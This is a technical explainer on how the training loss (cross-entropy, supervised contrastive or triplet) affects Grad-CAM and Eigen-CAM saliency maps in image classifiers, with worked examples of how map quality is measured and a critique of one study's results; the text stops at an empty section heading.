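# How the training loss changes an image classifier's saliency maps: supervised contrastive learning compared with cross-entropy

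## What losses and what saliency maps are being compared?

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a picture for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A saliency map, which some papers call a feature attribution, is a heatmap that estimates how much each region of the picture contributes to that output. People use these maps to check, for example, whether a network's "cow" score comes from the cow or from the meadow behind it. The map depends on both the picture and the network, and the network depends on its loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss. Supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, is a newer alternative that uses the same labels in a different way.

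The two losses seem to produce different maps. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) trains networks of the same design with each loss and shows some of their maps side by side, made with a popular method called Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, the cross-entropy network's maps spread widely over the frame, while the SupCon network's maps sit more tightly on the object in the middle. The contrast is weaker on ImageNet-S50, a set of larger photographs in fifty classes. A few sample pictures are weak evidence, but the paper's measurements of map size support the same conclusion.

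Here, "object" means the pixels inside the labelled thing's outline or bounding box, and "context" means all other pixels. A map that covers most of the image must include some context unless the object fills the image. A tight map can still miss the object and highlight a patch of sky, for example. ImageNet-S50 includes object outlines, so we can measure how much of a map falls inside them. CIFAR-10 has no outlines, so whether a map is on the object has to be judged by eye.

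### The three losses

A network trained with cross-entropy ends in a layer that computes one number per class, the logit $s_c$. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_y$$

If a picture of a cat gets logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the cat's probability is 0.67 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same loss, because it depends only on the gaps between logits. Anything that widens the gap between the right class and the others therefore lowers the loss. The formula has no term for where in the picture the evidence lies, and the loss is calculated for each picture separately.

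SupCon has no class scores in it at all. The network turns each picture into an embedding, here a vector of length one, and the loss compares the embeddings within a training batch. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define it as follows. Pick one picture $i$ as the anchor. Its positives $P(i)$ are the other pictures of the same class in the batch, its negatives are the pictures of other classes, and $A(i)$ is everything in the batch except the anchor. The anchor's contribution to the loss is

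$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{u_{ip}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}u_{ia}},\qquad u_{ia}=e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}$$

The dot product $z_i\cdot z_p$ is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near embeddings from far ones. The SupCon loss is low when embeddings of the same class point in a common direction and embeddings of other classes point elsewhere.

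Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the batch contains two cats and two dogs. The anchor cat is at $(1,0)$, the other cat at $(0.8,0.6)$, one dog at $(0.6,-0.8)$ and the other dog at $(0,1)$. The anchor's dot products with them are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Dividing by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 4.95 for the cat, 3.32 for the nearer dog and 1 for the farther one, so the loss is $-\log(4.95/9.27)=0.63$. The loss drops to 0.34 if training turns the nearer dog until it is also at right angles to the anchor, or to 0.46 if training instead moves the other cat exactly onto the anchor.

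Lower temperatures concentrate the training on the images from other classes that are most similar to the anchor. Khosla and colleagues show from the gradient of the loss that each negative pushes on the anchor in proportion to its term in the denominator. In the example, the nearer dog supplies 77% of the dogs' combined weight. At a temperature of 0.1, it would supply more than 99%. Both studies used low temperatures. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1 for all their results, and Arrighi and colleagues used 0.07.

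Each picture enters the batch as two randomly altered copies (cropped, flipped, recoloured), so every anchor has at least one positive. Self-supervised contrastive learning, which has no labels, uses the other copy as the anchor's only positive. The supervised loss takes the average over positives outside the logarithm. With the average inside, the accuracy of Khosla and colleagues' network on ImageNet, the large standard benchmark for image classification, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

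Triplet loss is an older relative, and Arrighi and colleagues include it as a third condition. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it for recognising faces. It takes an anchor $a$, one positive $p$ and one negative $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\{0,\ \|z_a-z_p\|^2-\|z_a-z_n\|^2+\alpha\}$$

The margin $\alpha$ sets how much farther from the anchor the negative has to be than the positive, in squared distance. Once a triplet reaches that margin, its loss is zero. In the cat and dog example, the squared distances from the anchor are 0.4 to the other cat and 0.8 to the nearer dog. With the margin of 0.3 that Arrighi and colleagues chose, the sum is 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the loss is zero, whereas SupCon would keep pulling the cats together and pushing the dogs away. Schroff and colleagues wanted the loss to stop at the margin so that pictures of one person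 could spread out in the embedding space instead of collapsing onto a point.

Most triplets soon have no effect on training, so useful ones have to be found. A semi-hard negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but still within the margin. For example, a dog at squared distance 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1. Schroff and colleagues found that early in training, the hardest negatives, those closer to the anchor than the positive is, can make the network give every picture the same embedding. Arrighi and colleagues also search for semi-hard negatives, and use hard ones when a batch has no semi-hard ones.

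### How a contrastive network gets a class score

All the networks in this comparison are ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks. Most of a ResNet is its backbone, which turns the picture into a feature map, a coarse grid with one vector of features for each region. Each entry in those vectors is a channel, and a channel's values across the grid show where one learned feature is active. The feature map has 512 channels in ResNet-18, which Arrighi and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, and 2,048 in ResNet-50, which they train on ImageNet-S50. The network then averages each channel over the grid to get a single vector for the whole picture.

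In a cross-entropy network, a linear layer turns that vector into logits, and the layer and the backbone learn together. Contrastive training takes two stages. In the first, a two-layer projection head maps the averaged vector to a 128-dimensional embedding, and the contrastive loss is computed on that embedding. The experimenter then discards the projection head and freezes the backbone. In the second stage, a linear probe, which is a single classification layer, learns to predict the class from the frozen features. Arrighi and colleagues train the probe for 100 passes over the training data. Khosla and colleagues train theirs with cross-entropy and report that as few as ten passes are enough.

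The "SupCon classifier" in such a comparison is a hybrid, because its last layer, the probe, comes from ordinary classification training. Without a probe, a contrastive network outputs only an embedding and has no logit for "cat", so saliency methods that explain class scores can't be applied to it. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, instead explain the similarity that the network computes between two pictures, which is what contrastive training acts on. Each explanation consists of two maps, one per picture, and the map of a cat can change depending on the other picture, so these maps are a poor match for the single map of a cross-entropy network. Arrighi and colleagues attach the probe and trace gradients from its logits back into the frozen backbone. Their SupCon maps therefore describe the backbone and probe together, and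 part of any difference from cross-entropy could in principle come from the probe.

### Grad-CAM, worked on four cells

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the idea that the last convolutional layer is the best place to look, since its features are already about things like object parts and still have a position in the picture. For a class $c$ with logit $s_c$, and a feature map whose $k$-th channel is $A^k$ on a grid of $h$ by $w$ cells, the method computes

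$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Take a picture with a cat at the top left and grass along the bottom, and a toy network whose feature map has four cells and two channels. The first channel responds to fur and the second to grass:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

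Averaging over the cells gives 3 for fur and 3.5 for grass. If the classification layer weights fur by 2 and grass by −1, the cat logit is $6-3.5=2.5$.

The gradients come first. Raising one fur cell by 1 raises the fur average by a quarter and the logit by 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 in all four cells of the fur channel. By the same reasoning it is −0.25 in every cell of the grass channel. Next, Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel to get the channel weights $\alpha_k$, here simply 0.5 and −0.25. Then it multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels up:

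$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&1.5\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves 4 and 1.5 in the top row and zeros below. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to keep only the evidence for the class, because they think negative cells probably belong to some other class. They report that maps without this step locate objects less well. Finally, interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Arrighi and colleagues also rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. After that, brightness shows only how the evidence was spread, not how strong it was in absolute terms.

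Now change one number. Let the classification layer weight grass by +1, as it might if the training photographs showed most cats on lawns. The picture and the feature map stay the same, but the weighted sum becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2.5\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and every cell is positive. The map has spread from the cat to the context. In a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, as ResNets do, the channel weights are the classification layer's own weights for the class, up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this, and it makes Grad-CAM equivalent in such networks to an earlier method, Class Activation Mapping, apart from the ReLU. A Grad-CAM map there has exactly two ingredients: where the features are active, and how much the class score counts each of them. A loss could widen or narrow the map through either one.

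A saliency map also depends on which class it explains. Arrighi and colleagues use the class the network predicts rather than the labelled one, so when two networks disagree about an image, their maps explain different classes.

### Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class

*Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) needs no logit, gradient or probe. It lays the feature map out as a table with one row per cell and one column per channel. It then finds the first principal component, the single mixture of channels that captures the most activity in the table, and gives each cell its score on that mixture. The toy feature map becomes four rows: $(8,0)$, $(4,2)$, $(0,4)$ and $(0,8)$. The strongest mixture is roughly 0.62 of fur plus 0.79 of grass, and the cells score 4.9 and 4.0 in the top row and 3.2 and 6.3 in the bottom row. The brightest cell is a grass cell, and it would be the brightest for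 any class because the calculation doesn't use the class.

*CAManim* (2023) shows this in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where Eigen-CAM highlights the dog although the class in question is the cat. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin regard Eigen-CAM's independence from the classifier as a strength. When they added adversarial noise, a tiny disturbance designed to make a network misclassify, the Grad-CAM maps changed, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical and on the object. This stability is useful for finding objects but is a weakness when explaining a decision, because a map that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot show what caused the change. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

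Eigen-CAM is still useful for comparing losses because it applies exactly the same computation to a cross-entropy backbone and a SupCon backbone. The probe therefore cannot cause any difference between their Eigen-CAM maps.

A principal component is defined only up to its sign, and flipping the sign turns the bright parts of the map dark. The code in aitlas, a software library for satellite images, subtracts each channel's average first, with a comment that the image otherwise comes out negative. On the toy example, the sign is still ambiguous after that subtraction. The scores are either 6.1, 1.7, −2.6 and −5.2 or the same numbers with their signs reversed, so either the cat or the grass is brightest. PyPI's *grad cam* page, which describes the library that Arrighi and colleagues used, lists a newer variant of Eigen-CAM that corrects for this ambiguity.

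### How coarse the maps are

A real Grad-CAM heatmap has more than four cells, but it is still coarse. It has only the resolution of the layer it comes from (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), and interpolation produces the smooth blobs in published figures. For a ResNet-50 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last block gives a 7 by 7 grid, according to *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025). Each of the grid's 49 numbers corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

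CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. Arrighi and colleagues adapt their ResNet-18 to them with a smaller first filter, but do not give the size of the final grid. A similar adaptation in nenya, an open-source package with its own SupCon code, halves the picture three times, which leaves a 4 by 4 grid. If theirs does the same, each CIFAR-10 map is made from sixteen numbers, and an object in the middle of the frame may cover only the central four cells. Whether a map looks "wide" or "tight" would then depend on how much weight the twelve cells around the edge receive.

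## How can one measure whether a map is tight, on the object, or true to the network?

The word "focused" can refer to four properties of a saliency map. Compactness is how small an area holds most of the map's weight, wherever that area is. Localisation is how much of the weight falls on the object. Class-specificity is how much the map changes when it explains a different class for the same picture. Faithfulness is how well the map matches what the network's output depends on. Arrighi and colleagues measure all four, calling the first three complexity, coherence and contrastivity. They also measure continuity, which is how little the map changes under slight noise.

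A photograph of a cow in a meadow might have a watermark in one corner. If the network recognises cows by the watermark, a correct map is a small bright spot in that corner, which is compact and faithful but not on the cow. If the cow fills the frame and the network uses all of it, a correct map is on the object but not compact. An Eigen-CAM map may lie on the cow, but it would be the same map for "tractor", so it is not class-specific. A map can also lie on the cow when the "cow" score comes from the grass, and nobody could tell this by looking at the map.

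In practice too, methods that locate the object can differ in how faithful their maps are to the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven map methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In scans with a malignant tumour, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion. But the methods differed substantially in how far the network's confidence fell when the highlighted regions were removed.

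### Compactness, read as an area

The usual measure of compactness is entropy. Divide each pixel's value by the map's total, so that the shares $p_i$ add up to 1, and compute

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

If a map spreads its weight equally over $N$ pixels, each pixel's share is $1/N$ and the entropy is $\ln N$. Any entropy $H$ can therefore be read as an area, where $e^H$ is the number of equally weighted pixels that would give the same entropy. This conversion requires the natural logarithm. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), a study of how reliable such measures are, uses that logarithm in its definition of the measure.

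A uniform map has an entropy of 6.93 on a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and 10.82 on a picture of 224 by 224. Entropies from the two datasets are therefore comparable only after they are converted to shares of the picture. An entropy of 6.5 on the small picture corresponds to 665 pixels, or 65% of the picture, while an entropy of 10 on the large one corresponds to about 22,000 pixels, or 44%.

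The first toy Grad-CAM map of the cat, with values 4, 1.5, 0 and 0, has an entropy of 0.59 and covers 1.8 of the four cells. The second, in which grass counts in favour of "cat", has values 4, 2.5, 1 and 2. Its entropy is 1.28, and it covers 3.6 cells.

The result depends on how one processes the map first. Arrighi and colleagues subtract the lowest value when they rescale their maps. Doing this to the second toy map gives 3, 1.5, 0 and 1, and reduces its size from 3.6 cells to 2.7. This step also removes any uniform background from a map. How one handles negative values also matters. The toy picture's centred Eigen-CAM scores of 6.1, 1.7, −2.6 and −5.2 cover 2.6 cells if one shifts the lowest value to zero, but 3.6 if one takes absolute values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) switches off the absolute-value step for nearly all its measures in Quantus, the software library that Arrighi and colleagues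 also use.

Averages need care as well. Papers usually average the entropy over many images, and the exponential of an average entropy is the geometric mean of the areas:

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}H_k\Big)=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n}N_k\Big)^{1/n}$$

Two maps that cover 100 and 900 pixels have a mean area of 500 pixels, but averaging their entropies and converting the result back to an area gives 300, the geometric mean. A difference between two average entropies therefore corresponds to a ratio of geometric mean areas. If one network's average entropy is 0.4 lower than another's, the geometric mean area of its maps is about a third smaller, but the ordinary mean could differ by another amount.

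The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is an alternative. With the $D$ pixel values sorted from smallest to largest,

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D}(2i-D-1)\,e_i}{D\sum_{i=1}^{D}e_i}$$

This sparseness measure is 0 for a uniform map and almost 1 when a single pixel out of many holds all the weight, so a higher score means a tighter map. The toy maps score 0.61 and 0.25. Arrighi and colleagues list a sparseness measure of this kind alongside entropy, but report only entropy in their main results.

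Neither measure depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels at random would leave both scores unchanged, although the result would look like static. Grad-CAM's interpolation prevents such scatter but also limits how tight a map can be. If only one cell in the middle of a 7 by 7 grid is active, linear interpolation to 224 by 224 pixels turns it into a blob with an entropy of about 7.9, equivalent to about 2,800 equally bright pixels. That is more than 5% of the picture, however small the feature that activated the cell.

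### Localisation

The simplest measure of localisation uses only the brightest point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) called it the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It counts a hit if the brightest point lies on an object of the right class and a miss otherwise, and the score is the proportion of hits. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around the object to make the comparison fair to very coarse maps.

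They also tested a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on VOC07, a standard set of photographs, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Class Activation Mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, scored 80.8%, but another map method scored only 68.1% with one of the networks, which is below the baseline. On COCO, where scenes are more crowded, the baseline scored only 27.7%. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) cites a finding that a preference for the centre explains most of the success in locating objects with networks trained only on image labels. A good pointing score on centred photographs is therefore weak evidence until one compares it with the baseline's score.

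The spread of this score across images is easy to mistake for uncertainty in the hit rate. Each image scores either 0 or 1, so a hit rate of 80% always comes with a standard deviation of 0.40 across images. The standard error of the hit rate is much smaller, about 0.013 with 1,000 independent images.

The energy pointing game uses the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced it as the share of the map's weight that falls inside the object's bounding box. With $m_i$ for the map's value at pixel $i$, and $s_i$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere,

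$$E=\frac{\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

If the cat's outline takes up the top row of the toy picture, the first map scores 100% and the second 68%. A uniform map's score equals the share of the picture that the object occupies. A score of 60% is therefore no better than a uniform map's for a cow that fills 60% of the frame, but very good for a bird that fills 5%.

Arrighi and colleagues combine the pointing game with attribution localisation, which they describe as how much of the attribution falls inside the object's outline. This description matches the energy pointing game, but with an outline instead of a box. However, their printed formula counts every pixel above zero equally, however faint, so the second toy map would score 50% instead of 68%.

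These scores mostly reward precision. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether a method could detect that a class was absent. They made maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold.

A more basic limit is that an outline shows where the object is, which need not be where the network's evidence is. Arrighi and colleagues state the assumption that the network should mainly use the object and not the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a classifier that exploits context will get a low score even if its map is faithful. In an example that Zhang and colleagues call a failure, the network's attention goes to the faucet because faucets and sinks usually appear together, but the map may be an accurate account of what the network used. So when one loss gives lower localisation scores than another, we can't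 tell from the scores alone whether the network uses more context or its maps are less accurate.

### Class-specificity

One way to measure class-specificity is to make two maps of the same picture for two classes and compare them. Arrighi and colleagues use the structural similarity index, SSIM, which engineers developed for comparing images. Within a small window, for maps $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

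$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0, so a lower value means more class-specific maps.

The choice of the second class matters a lot, and Arrighi and colleagues draw it at random from all the others. For a cat picture it may well be "truck", and if nothing in the picture supports that class, the ReLU in Grad-CAM can leave a blank map. The SSIM between a clear map and a blank one is close to 0. This shows only that the network detected no truck, although it looks like excellent class-specificity.

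*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) sets a harder test by comparing a method's maps for the network's two most likely classes. It measures the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map, and a method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. Across four convolutional architectures and two datasets, most of the five established methods tested failed to separate the two classes. The paper's example of nearly identical maps comes from Grad-CAM.

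Arrighi and colleagues also use SSIM to measure continuity. They add slight random noise to the picture, make a new map and compare it with the old one. This time, a higher value is better. A method that drew the same blob on every picture would get a perfect score, so continuity matters only for maps that pass other tests.

The grid pointing game measures class-specificity and localisation together, without needing object outlines. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) join pictures of different classes into a mosaic, make a map for each class, and compute the share of positive weight that falls in that class's cell. Chance is 25% on a 2 by 2 mosaic and 11% on a 3 by 3 one. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) ran the test on CIFAR-10, which has no object outlines.

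The grid game cannot distinguish a map that highlights the object from one that highlights its context, because it counts the whole cell as correct. A "cow" map that highlights only the meadow behind the cow gets full marks. The score can also change while the network's predictions stay the same. Gairola and colleagues constructed two classification layers that give the same predictions for every input, and in their example the maps scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other.

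The game also relies on the network taking its evidence from the correct cell. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) ensures this with a setting called DiFull, where only one cell can influence the class score. Grad-CAM and most related methods do worse there than on the ordinary mosaic, because they also highlight a second picture of the same class. Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights in every cell, so it highlights a second cow just as it does the first, even if the second has no effect on the score.

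### Faithfulness

Tests of faithfulness change the picture and record what the network does. In pixel flipping, also called deletion, one removes the pixels in order from most to least important according to the map, and tracks the probability $p(t)$ of the class after removing a fraction $t$ of them. The score is the area under this curve:

$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as successive quarters of the picture disappear, the area under the deletion curve is 0.33. With a poor map, it might fall to 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, for an area of 0.69. A lower area is better for deletion. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better.

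Papers differ on whether a higher or lower area is better, so the direction is worth checking in each one. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) and Gairola and colleagues delete the least important pixels first, which makes a higher area better. Arrighi and colleagues print a formula for the area under the *drop* in the score, where higher would be better. However, they describe the area under the remaining score, where lower is better, as in the standard Quantus version.

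Deletion needs no object outlines and makes no assumption about which pixels the network ought to use. However, its result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. A photograph with many blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may collapse because the image is strange, not because evidence is missing.

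Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the way patches are removed affects the deletion score, where lower is better. When they replaced patches with an extreme dark value, the best map method scored 0.346 and a random order of deletion scored 0.355, so the maps seemed almost useless. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. This cleaner removal relies on the attention mechanism of transformers, which ResNets lack. For ResNets, a variant called ROAD can fill the gaps with noisy estimates from the rest of the picture, but the result is still an artificial image.

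The problem is worse when one compares networks instead of map methods. Suppose network A's area under the deletion curve is 0.8 when pixels are deleted at random and 0.5 when they are deleted in the order set by its map, while network B's areas are 0.5 and 0.2. B has the better raw score because it is more sensitive to missing pixels, but both maps improve on random deletion by 0.3. A random-order score for each network would separate this sensitivity from the quality of the map, but Arrighi and colleagues report none. They concede that the maps of cross-entropy networks may not be less faithful, and that pixel flipping may instead work more reliably on networks that are more robust to altered images.

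Class-specific maps also have an advantage in this test. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM over the classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random score of 0.512. A gap between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM could therefore come from the class information that only Grad-CAM uses, so comparing the losses within one map method is safer.

Finally, pixels are too fine a unit for these maps. On a 7 by 7 grid, interpolation alone determines which pixels within a cell are deleted first. *NObSP* (2026) deletes whole regions for this reason, and warns that no single measure is neutral across different kinds of map.

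## Does supervised contrastive training give tighter maps than cross-entropy?

In the only study that seems to have measured this directly, Arrighi and colleagues found that SupCon gave smaller maps than cross-entropy on both of their datasets and with both map methods. It is much less clear that the smaller maps sit more on the object. They also report a large gain in faithfulness, but that gain may have little to do with the maps.

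The comparison covers thirty networks, with five trained from different random seeds for each loss on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the three losses gave similar accuracy, with 95.32% for cross-entropy, 94.83% for SupCon and 94.68% for triplet loss. On ImageNet-S50 the contrastive networks were clearly less accurate, with 85.85% for SupCon and 82.55% for triplet loss against 89.17% for cross-entropy.

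Khosla and colleagues found the opposite on the full ImageNet, where a much deeper network, ResNet-200, reached 81.4% accuracy with SupCon, 0.8 points above the best cross-entropy result for the same design. ImageNet-S50, introduced in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021), has 64,431 training images, about a twentieth of ImageNet's 1.28 million. Either the smaller dataset or the differences in training recipe could explain why SupCon fell behind.

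The accuracy gap matters because each map explains the class the network predicts. At these accuracies, about 14% of the SupCon maps on ImageNet-S50 explain a wrong class, compared with 11% for cross-entropy and 17% for triplet loss. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that unequal accuracy may affect the maps. Scoring only the images every network classifies correctly would have removed this difference.

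The table gives their map scores. Each cell lists cross-entropy / SupCon / triplet loss, and a dash means the measure does not apply.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM | ImageNet-S50, Grad-CAM | ImageNet-S50, Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower = smaller map) | 6.81 / 6.39 / 6.71 | 6.15 / 6.00 / 6.05 | 10.20 / 9.70 / 10.07 | 9.66 / 9.40 / 10.04 |
| Brightest point on object (higher = better) | – | – | 0.84 / 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.62 |
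| Share of map on object (higher = better) | – | – | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Similarity between two classes' maps (lower = better) | 0.003 / 0.006 / 0.001 | – | 0.20 / 0.34 / 0.28 | – |
| Similarity after slight noise (higher = better) | 0.54 / 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.66 / 0.45 |
| Pixel flipping (lower = better) | 0.37 / 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.13 / 0.22 |

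### How much smaller the maps are

The clearest result is that SupCon gives more compact maps than cross-entropy. When compactness is converted to area, the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-10 cover 89% of the image with cross-entropy and 58% with SupCon. On ImageNet-S50, they cover 54% with cross-entropy and 33% with SupCon. The Eigen-CAM maps shrink less, from 46% to 39% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 24% on ImageNet-S50, but the probe cannot cause this difference because Eigen-CAM doesn't use it.

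These differences are far larger than the variation between training runs. Across the five runs, the entropies for cross-entropy and SupCon have standard deviations of at most 0.01, while the smallest gap between the two losses is 0.15. Another set of random seeds would almost certainly give the same order. However, all five runs of each loss used the same training recipe, so they can't show whether the order would hold under a different one.

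The cross-entropy maps on CIFAR-10 are almost uniform, covering 89% of the picture even after the rescaling that removes any uniform background. The supervised contrastive maps look strikingly different in the example pictures, but they are still fairly broad. On ImageNet-S50, the maps have a finer grid and the examples look less different, but supervised contrastive training gives a slightly larger relative reduction in area, 39% compared with 34% on CIFAR-10.

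The paper gives only averages, so we also can't tell how the shrinkage is spread across the pictures. The drop of 0.42 in average entropy on CIFAR-10 could mean that SupCon makes every map about a third smaller, or that it makes a third of the maps 72% smaller and leaves the rest unchanged.

Triplet loss is also contrastive, but it does not consistently give tight maps. On CIFAR-10, its Grad-CAM maps cover 80% of the picture, which is closer to cross-entropy than to SupCon. On ImageNet-S50, its Eigen-CAM maps cover 46%, about 1.5 times as much as cross-entropy's. Arrighi and colleagues describe triplet loss's maps on ImageNet-S50 as scattered and rarely focused on one detail. Entropy does not measure how scattered a map is, so the 47% for its Grad-CAM maps on that dataset probably makes them look better than they are.

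The triplet networks' scattered maps show that not every contrastive loss tightens the maps. These networks also had a projection head and a separately trained probe, which makes it less likely that those two components are enough to tighten the maps. However, the triplet networks were the least accurate on ImageNet-S50, 6.6 points below cross-entropy, so their maps may be scattered because their features are weaker.

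The triplet results also show that example images can exaggerate a difference between losses. Arrighi and colleagues write that the triplet maps in their CIFAR-10 examples are substantially more focused, but over the whole test set, the triplet Grad-CAM maps are only slightly smaller than the cross-entropy maps.

### Whether the smaller maps are on the object

Only ImageNet-S50 has object outlines, and the two map methods give opposite results on it. With Grad-CAM, the share of the map on the object rises from 0.63 with cross-entropy to 0.68 with SupCon. With Eigen-CAM, it falls from 0.71 to 0.68. The brightest point in Grad-CAM maps is on the object about equally often for both losses (0.84 for cross-entropy and 0.85 for SupCon). In Eigen-CAM maps, it is on the object slightly less often for SupCon (0.80) than for cross-entropy (0.83).

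Arrighi and colleagues call these scores too noisy to support a conclusion because their deviations are very large, such as 0.84 ± 0.37 for the Grad-CAM hit rate with cross-entropy. According to the caption, all deviations in the table are spreads over five runs, but those for the hit rates are almost certainly spreads across pictures. A yes-or-no score that averages 0.84 always has a spread of $\sqrt{0.84\times(1-0.84)}=0.37$ across pictures, and the other five deviations for this measure fit the same formula to within rounding. Runs are also unlikely to vary that much, since even four perfect runs and a fifth with a hit rate of 20% would give a deviation of only 0.36. The deviations of 0.24 to 0.29 for the share on the object are probably spreads across pictures too, since no other score in the table varies by more than 0.03 between runs.

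To turn these spreads into standard errors, we need the number of pictures. ImageNet-S50 has 752 validation pictures and 1,682 test pictures. Arrighi and colleagues say they used the test split, but according to the dataset's page, *ImageNet S*, the outlines for the test pictures are on an online evaluation server, not in the download. The scores therefore probably come from the validation pictures. The standard error of the hit rate is then $0.37/\sqrt{752}=0.013$, or 0.009 if they did use the test pictures.

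With 752 pictures, the difference between two hit rates has a standard error of about 0.02, treating the networks' scores as independent. SupCon's Grad-CAM lead of 0.01 over cross-entropy is therefore within the noise, and its Eigen-CAM deficit of 0.03 is weak evidence at best. With Grad-CAM, triplet loss scores 0.17 lower than cross-entropy, a gap of about eight standard errors, which is strong evidence that its maps miss the object more often.

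The share on the object is also more informative than the paper suggests. Compared with cross-entropy, SupCon raises it by 0.05 with Grad-CAM and lowers it by 0.03 with Eigen-CAM. The standard errors of these differences are about 0.013 and 0.014, so the increase is nearly four standard errors and the decrease about two. These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, which the paper doesn't report for localisation. If that variation is as small as for the other ImageNet-S50 scores, the Grad-CAM increase is probably real. The question stays open mainly because the two methods give opposite results.

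With Grad-CAM, the SupCon maps were 39% smaller than the cross-entropy maps, but the share of their weight on context fell only from 37% to 32%. If the weight were spread evenly and the maps had shrunk only by losing context, almost no weight would be left on the context. So the SupCon maps must also have contracted within the object. With Eigen-CAM, the maps also became smaller, but the share on context rose slightly, from 29% to 32%.

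Some of the Grad-CAM gain could also come from people's tendency to centre objects in photographs. Gao and colleagues overlaid the object outlines from all their validation and test pictures and found that the objects clustered in the centre. Arrighi and colleagues then cropped the pictures to their central part. If two networks both produce a blob in the middle of the frame, the smaller blob will usually have more of its weight on the object, even if neither blob follows the object's position. Scoring each map against the outlines from other pictures would test this, since any gain that remained would come from centring alone, but the paper has no such baseline.

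The paper's results don't support its closing claim that coherence, its word for localisation, is one of two properties that contrastive training especially improves. The results and discussion sections both describe the coherence scores as inconclusive, and the abstract lists improvements in faithfulness, complexity and continuity, but not coherence.

### Class-specificity and stability

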